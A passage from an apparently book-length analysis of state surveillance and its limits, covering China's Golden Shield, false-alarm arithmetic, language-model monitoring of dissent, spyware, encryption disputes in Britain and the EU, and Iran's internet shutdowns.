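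Xu tested this on Chinese counties, which the Golden Shield Project reached at different times. About 40 prefectures had finished its first phase, mainly databases and identity checks, by 2005, and some 280 others finished later. He compared how spending changed in the counties of each group, which removes fixed differences between the groups. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 per cent more in the early group. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

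The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties tried out in three waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu measured arrests with a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners. Each county with the cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year than counties without them, against an average of 0.13, which he describes as almost a doubling. Across 660 counties, that is roughly 60 more prisoners a year, which is few for a country of China's size. But the list includes only cases that outsiders heard about, and it would not normally include a petitioner whom police turn back at a railway station.

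Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first phase. The shortfall in these areas and education was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so the counties weren't simply moving money to the police. The evidence from the street cameras is weaker. Counties with cameras had about 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, but no clear difference in welfare centres or school pupils. Xu also counts lower grain and cotton output as a sign of reduced support for farmers. It might equally mean that towns in those counties were spreading over farmland, although he adjusts for population and industry.

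Prefectures that finished early may have had keener police chiefs, who would have raised security spending anyway. Xu answers that spending in these prefectures and the others had followed similar trends until then, and that earlier arrests didn't predict which counties got cameras. The gap in arrests between counties with and without cameras had closed by 2017. He suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide.

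### False alarms

Any system that looks for a few people among millions will flag many of the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a population of 10 million includes 1,000 organisers, and that a test flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 990 organisers and about 10,000 other people. The test classifies 99.9 per cent of the population correctly, but only 9 per cent of the people it flags are organisers.

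A court can't accept a flag from this test as proof, because it has to decide whether a particular person is guilty. If it convicted everyone the test flagged, it would convict about ten innocent people for every organiser. At most, a judge could treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph with security footage. A 2024 settlement barred the city's police from arresting anyone on a facial-recognition match alone.

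A secret police force may be satisfied with the same result, because it cares more about how many organisers it can remove. By questioning about 11,000 people, one in 900 of the population, it would find 990 of the 1,000 organisers. If it picked people at random, it would have to question 9.9 million to expect to find as many. Nobody has to compensate the other 10,000 people questioned, and some of them may give up useful names.

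The mistakes may even help the regime. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (Schneier on Security, September 2025) that if the authorities arrested only people they had legal grounds to arrest, everybody else would know they were safe, whereas occasional mistakes make everybody afraid. Such fear helps the regime only as long as obedience still offers protection. In the example, an organiser has a 99 per cent chance of being flagged and a bystander a 0.1 per cent chance, so staying out of politics is clearly safer. If the test wrongly flagged 20 per cent of bystanders, staying out would protect people much less, and the police would have two million suspects to question.

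Combining sources can reduce the errors. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both tests would flag about 980 organisers and only 10 other people. But mistakes are often related, because an organiser's sister may appear in the same photographs, phone records and payments as the organiser. If the second test also flagged a fifth of the people the first had wrongly flagged, 2,000 innocent people would remain and only a third of the suspects would be organisers.

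Facial recognition produces more false matches when it searches a larger collection of photographs. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, one search of a database of 30 million people would produce about 30 false matches.

### Cameras and crime

Most governments that install cameras say they are fighting crime, and there is evidence that cameras reduce it. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), a review of 40 years of research by Eric Piza and colleagues, found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras worked better when somebody was watching the footage. The review found no clear effect on violent crime. Most of the systems were ordinary cameras without facial recognition, so the review provides little evidence about what the newer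 software adds.

London's Metropolitan Police uses facial recognition on street crowds, and reported 962 arrests from it in the year to September 2025. The system scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts. That is a far better result than in the example's test, although these figures leave out people the software failed to recognise. The police were also looking for people already on a list, many of them wanted by the courts, and an officer could check each match on the spot. The figures don't show whether crime fell as a result.

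These are real benefits for shopkeepers and people afraid of being attacked, and camera footage can also clear an innocent suspect. But police can use the same system to find protesters just by putting different names on the list, unless a court approves the list and inspects the records of who searched for whom.

Uganda shows how easily a government can turn surveillance on new targets. President Yoweri Museveni pressed for cameras in the capital, Kampala, after a series of killings, including the murder of a senior police officer in 2017, and his government bought a system from the Chinese company Huawei. In November 2020 people rioted over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine, and security forces killed dozens. Police later said the cameras had helped them find suspects. Some of those suspects may have committed violent crimes, but police could use the same search to find people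 who had only marched.

### What people and officials hide

Surveillance systems depend on what people reveal, which is less when they are afraid. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". An AI system learns to recognise dissent from examples, but people who expect punishment stop writing what they think, and censors delete much of the rest. In experiments with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI censored less accurately as the amount of earlier censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people suddenly began to say what they believed. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but adding uncensored text from outside the country helped.

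Xu thinks governments have an incentive to hide arrests so that people keep talking. But this conflicts with using arrests to frighten them. One solution is to publicise a few arrests and conceal the rest.

People can hide their opinions more easily than their movements. A clerk who never criticises the government still has to take the train, buy food and show an identity card. Protesters can avoid some tracking by leaving their phones at home, but Schneier points out that they then can't film police violence or arrange where to meet friends. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters wore masks, shone lasers at cameras and sheltered behind umbrellas, but police reportedly still used AI to identify some of them (Cevallos, *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, 2025).

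Protesters may not need to hide from facial recognition if enough of them turn out. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use it to identify and fine people who attended banned Pride marches. At least 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish participants. The software could have identified many of them, but the government would have had to fine a crowd the size of a city with an election due within a year. A government willing to kill protesters might not have been deterred.

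Xu notes that county leaders in China worry about unrest because their careers depend on local stability, which gives them a reason to hide bad news from their superiors. The ticket alerts help them do this, because when police take a petitioner off a train to Beijing, they may also be preventing the central government from learning about a corrupt county chief. A surveillance system that gives local police more information can therefore leave the ruler with less. Officials may also exaggerate the number of dangerous people on their lists to get a larger budget.

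The digital system has not replaced these officials. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes a system that merges digital technology with grassroots organisations, so people still supply and act on much of the information. A neighbourhood official who likes a family, or takes money from them, can leave out information about them.

### Language models as readers

Schneier wrote in 2025 that governments could examine only a limited number of people closely, because close examination doesn't scale. Language models weaken that limit. Earlier systems searched for banned words, which people avoided by using puns and code words. A language model can often recognise a complaint or joke about the president from its meaning, even without a banned word.

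A language model can also read messages much more cheaply than people can. Suppose 10 million people each send 20 messages a day, and a person takes five seconds to read one. Reading them all would take about 35,000 people working eight-hour days. If the messages average 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, the model could read them for about $1,000 a day. But if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of messages, it would produce 200,000 false alarms a day. A second, more expensive model could check the flagged messages before any officer saw them.

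Language models may also ease Yang's dilemma. Most are trained on text from around the world, much of it uncensored, so a censor can start with a model that can already detect criticism people in his country no longer dare to write.

China provides some of the clearest evidence of such use. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 items, prepared so that a language model could flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for detecting calls for protests against China in Western countries. In October it described a user who had asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The Golden Shield Project already did something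 similar with petitioners, but the request doesn't show that anyone built the proposed system.

Cevallos reports that Egypt's government uses AI to search social media for signs of coming protests, and that advanced AI systems in Iran and Saudi Arabia automatically delete criticism. He works for an organisation that trains activists. He doesn't say in his short essay which of these systems use language models.

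Democracies are also adopting such tools. The Guardian and its partners reported in March 2025 that Israeli military intelligence was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Many of the people recorded live under Israeli military rule and can't vote in Israeli elections, so the democratic check on the model's use is weak. The same month, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The Axios report didn't establish what kind of AI it was.

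The United States government already holds tax, health and travel records on its residents. Schneier says the government largely followed the laws against combining them until 2025, when officials took data from several agencies and the contractor Palantir joined separate sources into one system. When different offices keep records for different purposes, residents have some protection, because an official has to request each record and explain why. Combining the records removes much of that protection, even if the government collects nothing new.

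Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about what a language model could do with personal data. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Dario Amodei argued that AI could automatically assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, across the whole population. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal. Amodei and the Pentagon could both be right, because a law written to restrict wiretaps may not cover an agency that buys data and has a model read it.

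### Exports

A government that can't develop these systems can buy them. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms, partly from a bibliography of AI surveillance sales to 75 countries. The bibliography includes a "safe city" system that Huawei supplied to Laos in 2015. It also includes sales from democracies, such as security equipment from the German company Bosch for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police to use against drug smugglers.

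Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, whose research produced that bibliography, said in an interview with the Human Rights Foundation that China subsidises some sales, but many rulers want the systems anyway and also buy from American, European and Israeli companies. He compares the trade to that in conventional arms rather than nuclear weapons, because so many firms can supply the systems. He thinks one country's restrictions make the best equipment harder to get and more expensive, but a determined buyer can probably find something similar elsewhere.

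The system gives the local police a new way to watch the opposition. If the seller's engineers continue to maintain it, they may also be able to view the camera feeds, which may let a foreign government monitor the police.

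## Encryption and secure phones

Cameras and databases help a government only if it can read what they collect. Encryption turns a message into what looks like random text, which only somebody with the right key, a long secret number, can turn back. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot give the police a readable copy.

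Encryption is among the technologies that come closest to being purely a defense for subjects. The phone's owner holds the key, the apps are free, two people are enough to make it work, and it blocks outside readers without recording anything about them. A tenant's door lock has much the same features, except that the police can break it by force, which they can't do to a good cipher.

### Trying every key

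An attacker who has only the scrambled text can always try every possible key. A key of 128 bits (binary digits) has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second, which is beyond today's fastest supercomputers, would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. AES, the cipher that most phones use, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40 per cent more computation from the defender but multiplies the attacker's work by 3.4 × 10³⁸, a far greater improvement than the one Siena ruined itself to make to its walls.

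Short keys are much less secure. DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, had a 56-bit key, and the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman complained at the time that this was too short. The same imaginary computer would try every DES key in under a tenth of a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

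Two people who have never met also need to agree on a key while the police are listening. Diffie and Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. In an example with small numbers, everybody knows 23 and 5. Amina's phone secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. Bilal's phone secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. Her phone then raises 19 to the power of 6, and his raises 8 to the power of 15. Both phones divide their results by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19 but neither secret number. He could find the secrets by trial here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

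A large quantum computer could break the encryption on messages, if anyone manages to build one, and a government might store messages now in the hope of reading them later. Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, added methods meant to resist quantum decryption in 2023, and Apple's iMessage did the same in 2024.

The company still has some control. Amina's phone normally gets Bilal's number through the company's server, so a dishonest company could send each of them a number of its own instead and read their messages. Signal users can rule this out by comparing a code in person, though probably few do. A company could also send out an altered version of its app.

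### Getting into the phone

Governments mostly target phones, where the messages are readable, rather than try to break the encryption. The easiest way to get the messages is to stop the phone's owner. Schneier on Security points out that encryption doesn't help someone whom a border agent forces to unlock a phone. If police seize a phone in a raid, they may target the owner's contacts next.

Police who want to unlock a phone without its owner's help must guess the passcode, which usually has only four or six digits. An iPhone's hardware allows at most one guess about every 80 milliseconds, but at that speed police could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 13 minutes and all the six-digit codes in less than a day. The phone therefore makes them wait after several wrong guesses, and its owner can set it to erase its data after ten. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove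 these limits from the phone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused because of the precedent it would set, as Jackson (2025) recounts in *UK Has Dropped Apple Backdoor Request, US Spy Chief Says*. The FBI then paid outsiders to get into the phone and dropped the case.

Spyware can infect a phone remotely. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, reads messages after the phone has decrypted them and can switch on the microphone. Early versions required the victim to tap a link, but later ones could infect the phone through a message the victim never saw. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International have found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists, human rights activists and opposition politicians in many countries. In 2022, Spain's government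 announced that Pegasus had infected its own prime minister's phone.

This kind of attack is expensive. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a setup fee. At $65,000 a phone, a government would pay $650 billion to watch 10 million people but only $65 million to watch 1,000 organisers. Schneier therefore recommends encryption to protect against mass surveillance, but warns that it can't stop an agency like the US National Security Agency from getting into a particular phone. The price could fall as AI models get better at finding the software flaws that spyware exploits.

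Apple has tried to raise the price of hacking an iPhone. Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, makes the phone less convenient but leaves attackers fewer ways in. It blocks most types of message attachments and FaceTime calls from strangers, and turns off some web features. In 2023 Citizen Lab reported that the mode had warned some users of a Pegasus attack as it happened. NSO may later have found a way to avoid triggering the warning, but the researchers had not seen that attack succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode. These findings are encouraging, but few people use the mode, and a successful infection might leave no trace.

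The later change, which Apple calls Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Much spyware relies on errors in how a program handles memory. For example, a program may set aside space for an incoming picture, and a specially made picture can make the program write past the end of that space and overwrite something important. New iPhones give each block of memory a secret tag, and the processor checks that every attempt to use the block carries the same tag. If the tags don't match, the program crashes before the intruder can take over. There are only 16 possible tags, so an attacker could sometimes guess correctly, but most wrong guesses cause a crash that investigators can study.

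This protection is always on, so it works even if the owner doesn't know she is a target. It also doesn't draw attention to her. Schneier advises people in countries where having Signal is incriminating to use WhatsApp, because everybody has it. But an activist with an old or cheap phone gets no benefit until she can replace it.

### Who wrote to whom

A government that can afford to hack 1,000 phones has to choose which ones, and metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when, helps it choose. Schneier says that Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage have to leave this information unencrypted to deliver messages, but companies differ in how much of it they keep. When an American grand jury demanded Signal's records in 2021, Signal could supply only the dates when each account was created and last connected. The phone company can still see when a phone contacts Signal's servers, and if another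 phone regularly receives something a moment later, an observer can guess that their owners are talking.

Such records are often enough to act on. An official who phones a newspaper twice on the night before it publishes a leak has probably given himself away, whatever he said. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, as saying that "we kill people based on metadata."

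David Chaum proposed a way to hide metadata in 1981. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of computers, preferably under different owners and in different countries. Each computer removes one layer, waits until it has a batch of messages, and passes them on in a new order, so somebody watching the lines can't match the messages going in with those coming out. Waiting makes the system slow, and it needs many users, because if only four people in a town use it, the police can question all four.

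Rogaway thinks his field neglected this problem. He compared the ten most cited papers that build on Chaum's with the ten most cited that build on an equally influential paper from the same period on encryption theory. The two groups shared no conference or journal, and the specialist cryptography conferences published none of the papers that build on Chaum's. He thinks academic cryptographers avoided the subject more because it was openly political than because it was hard to treat mathematically.

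### From Clipper to Apple's backups

A government can also require companies to build their products so that it can read messages. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt phone calls. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves and listen. The chip sent an identifying code with each call so that investigators would know which key to ask for, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking the code.

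In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user of the Clipper chip could try random codes until one passed the chip's checksum. The user could then talk without giving investigators a usable identifier. The cipher had an 80-bit key, but the checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so finding a code that passed took well under an hour on average. Few people bought the chip, campaign groups fought it, and the government gave it up within a few years.

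Later pressure was less public. According to Jackson, Apple planned to encrypt iCloud backups end to end but dropped the plan after the FBI objected. The backups mattered because they could contain messages that nobody could read in transit. In December 2022 Apple introduced the feature as an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection. It keeps the keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when the law requires it to (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

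Britain then targeted this setting. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain a way of supplying data to the authorities and generally forbids it to reveal the notice. Reason's *Apple Takes U.K. to Court Over Demand To Weaken Encryption* (2025) cites a Washington Post report that the notice to Apple covered everything any user worldwide had uploaded. British officials privately assured American officials that they wanted only the data of people already implicated in crimes such as terrorism. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts.

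If Apple had quietly complied, its customers might never have found out. A secret notice keeps customers from learning who holds the encryption keys, which is what they most need to know.

The United States objected to the demand, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about China, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Singh writes in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that Britain later issued a new notice that applied only to British users. Unlike Americans, those users had no powerful government to protect them from the British one.

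Apple challenged the new notice in the summer of 2026 before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government still refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) rejected the government's claim that confirming this would damage national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

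The tribunal expects to decide in 2027 whether the notice is lawful. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that the Act doesn't let the government dictate which security features a company offers. Apple says it has never built a back door. But Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain, so Apple holds the keys to its customers' backups, photos and notes there and can hand over the contents in response to a valid legal request. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* adds that iMessage, FaceTime and health data are still end-to-end encrypted.

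### Scanning before encryption

The European Union's dispute is about reading messages without changing their encryption. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have let authorities order client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. To look for known abuse images, the software reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that barely changes if someone resizes the picture. It then compares the fingerprint with a list and reports any match.

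Whoever writes the list of image fingerprints decides what the scanning software looks for. The phone's owner can't tell from the fingerprints whether the list covers only abuse images or also an opposition party's poster. Apple announced a system of this kind in 2021 and abandoned it the next year.

Britain already has a similar power under the Online Safety Act 2023, which could require companies to scan messages before encryption. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that Signal "would absolutely, 100% walk" if the government forced it to comply. Reason reports that the government then said it would not enforce the provision, admitting that the technology to scan messages securely did not exist.

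The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023. The member states dropped compulsory scanning only in their negotiating position of November 2025, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) still feared that this position would pressure companies into scanning "voluntarily".

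Since then the argument has mostly been about companies that choose to scan. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others have done so under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, which lapsed on 3 April 2026. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject a new version and 276 voted against rejecting it, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*. Rejection needed an absolute majority of 360, so the new version survived. But Parliament excluded any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", in the words of The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. Including "will be" also rules out scanning a message just before the phone encrypts it.

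The exemption runs until April 2028, and negotiators are still arguing about a permanent law. Parliament wants providers to search only for known images, only in the messages of particular suspects, and only with a judge's approval. A proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, leaked on 1 December 2026. It would make voluntary scanning permanent and drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could let client-side scanning back in, according to the Netzpolitik article *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The next negotiating session was set for 8 December, and agreement was far from certain.

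### The case for access and the reply

For generations, judges have let police open letters and tap phones, and most people in democracies accept this. End-to-end encryption puts some evidence out of reach however strong the grounds for a search. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, argued that warrants would become meaningless. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, told Computer Weekly that its notices let it maintain long-standing abilities to investigate terrorism and serious crime as technology changes. An elected parliament passed the Act behind those notices, while a company, Apple, decided that no warrant would open its backups.

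The case for scanning private messages is strongest for child abuse. The victim may be too young to report it, and the abuser may be a parent. A picture that a company finds in a message can be the first evidence of the abuse. Police can't find such a child by hacking suspects' phones, because they have no suspect until somebody finds the picture. Companies send their reports to an American clearing house that reviews tens of millions of images a year, according to F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*. If companies stop scanning, some children whom police would have rescued will go on being abused.

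Cryptographers reply that a way in for one government is a weakness that others can use. In Greece, for example, intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping function in Vodafone's phone exchanges in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies, reportedly reaching systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

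These cases show that the danger is real, but not that every form of access is equally dangerous. Apple has long held the keys to most customers' backups, and no large-scale theft of those keys is publicly known. Demands from other governments may be the greater problem. A company without keys can tell any government that it is unable to open backups, but once it can open them for Britain, it can't plausibly say that to Russia. Since 2018 Apple has stored Chinese customers' iCloud keys in China, where a company owned by a provincial government runs the service.

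The objections to scanning everybody are stronger than those to searching one suspect's data. In a December 2026 letter, about 600 scientists from 34 countries told the EU's negotiators that no system for detecting new abuse images or child grooming has an error rate below a few per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a service that checked 100 million innocent messages a day would flag a million of them. The scientists also warned that attackers could get innocent people reported, and that governments could use the same system to find memes that mock them. The scientists support searches of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

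Police have other methods. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests. But such operations work best against criminals who use their own service, and most child abusers use the same apps as everybody else. A society that refuses general scanning will therefore miss some of them. It has to weigh the safety of the children they abuse against the safety of everybody a future government might use the same software to find.

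Rogaway objects to how officials usually frame this choice, with privacy as a private benefit and security as a public one. He argues that privacy is a public good too, because societies need dissent to improve. His example is a 1971 burglary in which activists took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. The files helped expose the bureau's campaign against political groups. He thinks modern surveillance would have led to the burglars' prompt arrest, and that people who expected this would never have tried.

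### Which cryptography helps whom

Encryption can work for either side, depending on who has the key. Rogaway thinks ordinary encryption tends to help the weak, since it is cheap and easy to share. But the same mathematics protects a film company from its customer when the company sends her an encrypted film and locks the key inside a device she can't open.

Identity-based encryption lets Amina write to Bilal using just his email address as the public key, without first getting a key from his phone. This is convenient, but a central authority has to issue Bilal's secret key, and it can work out everybody else's too. A government would need to capture only that authority to read everyone's messages. Designers can reduce the danger by splitting the authority's master key among several bodies, as Rogaway acknowledges, but users would then have to trust those bodies not to collude.

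Rogaway is also suspicious of differential privacy, a method of adding small random errors to a database's answers so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person is in it. This protects people from whoever asks the questions, but the main threat is often the database's owner. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that in some versions people keep their own data and add the errors before sending anything. Rogaway predicted that organisations would almost always collect the data centrally anyway. He was only partly right, because although the US Census Bureau collected the 2020 census centrally and added errors before publishing the results, Apple has used the version that adds them on the phone since 2016.

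Fully homomorphic encryption lets a company compute on data it can't read. In 2015 Rogaway doubted that this would ever be practical and feared it would serve as political cover. He quotes an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who imagined the government collecting everybody's data in encrypted form, with a court and an agency each using a key to reveal the suspects. Apple has since used a form of homomorphic encryption to identify unknown callers without learning their numbers, so the technical doubt looks dated. The political worry remains, because under the DARPA official's scheme the government would still hold a copy of everything, and the court and the agency could agree to decrypt it.

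The cypherpunks, a movement of programmers that began in the late 1980s, hoped that cryptography would shield individuals from power, and many of them wanted privacy for citizens but openness for governments. But the encryption that protects citizens also protects rulers' secrets. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed planned air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group and set some of the messages to delete themselves. The public learned of the discussion only because the officials had added a journalist to the group by mistake.

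Cheap encryption helps rulers less than it helps their subjects, because governments had code rooms and trusted couriers long before smartphones, while a dissident a generation ago had almost no secure way to communicate. Encryption may even make some rulers less safe, since military officers can use Signal to plan a coup as easily as students can use it to plan a march.

A government that can't read an app's messages can try to replace the app. Russia blocked Signal in August 2024. Since September 2025 it has required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app that has no end-to-end encryption.

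## Internet shutdowns and satellite links

When Russia blocked Signal, it stopped one app and left the network running. A government can also shut down the network in a district or a whole country, which stops messages however well they are encrypted. People then look for a connection the government doesn't control, and the government tries to cut that off too. Iran's government and its opponents have repeated this cycle several times since 2019.

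### How a government cuts a country off

Nearly all data between Iran and the rest of the world passes through the state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. The only other main gateway belongs to a research institute that mostly serves universities, as Aceto, Persico and Pescapè explain in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). A few engineers at the state company can therefore disconnect most of the country's 90 million people. In countries such as Russia, where many companies have their own links abroad, the government has to order each of them to stop service.

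Iran's internet shutdowns have become harder to detect from abroad. Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. In 2019 Iran withdrew many of these announcements, and the share of its address blocks visible from abroad fell from 85 to 55 per cent, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). In 2022 and 2026 it left the announcements in place and discarded the traffic at the gateway, so the addresses still looked reachable. Counting the machines that reply to test messages can also mislead. After each shutdown in 2026, the number of Iranian machines that seemed to reply rose to 3.6 times its normal level, but equipment at the gateway was faking most of the extra replies.

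A total blackout also hurts the government, because banks and public offices need a network. Iran has therefore built a National Information Network, which carries traffic inside the country when the links abroad are down, so the government can sustain a shutdown for longer. The head of its cyberspace centre, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, said in November 2026 that domestic banking, taxi and messaging services keep working in a shutdown, although the network is behind schedule (Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026)).

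A government can also block all foreign traffic except to services on an approved list, called an allowlist or whitelist. Ordinary censorship blocks only the sites on a list. After the January 2026 shutdown, Iran allowed Google, Gmail, ChatGPT and the main app stores but blocked WhatsApp, which had mostly worked before. Under a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants for international access had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the access.

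During a shutdown, internet access becomes a favour that the government can grant or withdraw. Many officials stayed online during Iran's wartime blackout, according to The Straits Times' *How Starlink is helping Iranians evade wartime internet blackout*. *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* (Alimardani, 2026) describes the regime offering connections to people who would spread its message.

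### Iran from 2019 to 2026

Iran has had five major shutdowns since 2019. The figures below come mainly from Aceto and colleagues and from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka.

| Start | Occasion | Length | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Fuel-price protests | About 6 days | Near-total blackout |
| September 2022 | Protests after the death of Mahsa Amini | About 2 weeks | Mobile networks, at night, for about 100 hours in all |
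| June 2025 | War with Israel | About 12 days | International traffic down about 90% |
| January 2026 | Nationwide protests | 10 to 20 days | Machines visible from abroad down 98% |
| February 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | About 88 days | Machines visible from abroad down about 99% |

In 2022 the government kept fixed lines running to limit the economic damage, but in January 2026 it accepted far more damage. Traffic began to collapse on the evening of 8 January and had almost stopped a little over two hours later. For a time the authorities also cut the domestic network and landlines, so people couldn't make even local calls. The length of this shutdown depends on which partial recovery counts as the end. Late that month, traffic was still only a quarter of its level before the shutdown.

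The next shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli strikes. The monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide outage on record, according to SBS, though The Straits Times says Libya's in 2011 lasted six months. When the government began restoring service on 26 May, devices could connect but people could do little online. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) cites estimates that connectivity had returned to 86 per cent of its earlier level but traffic to only about 40 per cent. In October a government spokesperson said officials were still deliberately slowing the internet because of the war and the threat of cyberattacks, Radio Farda reported.

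NetBlocks put the direct cost of the 88 days at $3.287 billion, according to Independent Persian. That is about $37 million a day, or an average of $36 per Iranian over the whole period, but people who worked or sold things online lost much or all of their income, while many officials lost nothing.

The government has presented its wartime shutdowns as a defence of the whole country. In 2025 it said it was trying to stop Israeli cyberattacks, and cutting links abroad makes some such attacks harder. But ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) points out that the 2026 restrictions began with the protests, weeks before the war. Aghamiri later gave another reason, which was to keep the United States and Israel from influencing public opinion and so protect people's "psychological security". A government could use that reason to block almost any foreign website.

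### Ways round a shutdown

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts whatever a phone sends and passes it to a computer abroad, which forwards it to its destination. The censor can see the connection to that computer but not which site the person is visiting. Tor sends traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, an idea that goes back to Chaum's scheme for hiding metadata. Censors block the computers they can find, so Tor can also use short-lived relays that run in volunteers' web browsers.

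These tools need a connection out of the country. Feldstein notes that VPNs work best when a government blocks particular sites but leaves the network running. The strict allowlist of January 2026 blocked traffic to VPN servers abroad along with everything else not on the list, and Aceto and colleagues conclude that no tool relying on ordinary connections could work under it.

Phones can also relay messages across a crowd by Bluetooth, passing them directly from one phone to the next. Iranians downloaded Noghteha, a Persian version of the messaging app Bitchat, more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January. But researchers had found serious security flaws in Bitchat the previous summer, and Noghteha's makers don't publish its code, so users had to trust that it was safe.

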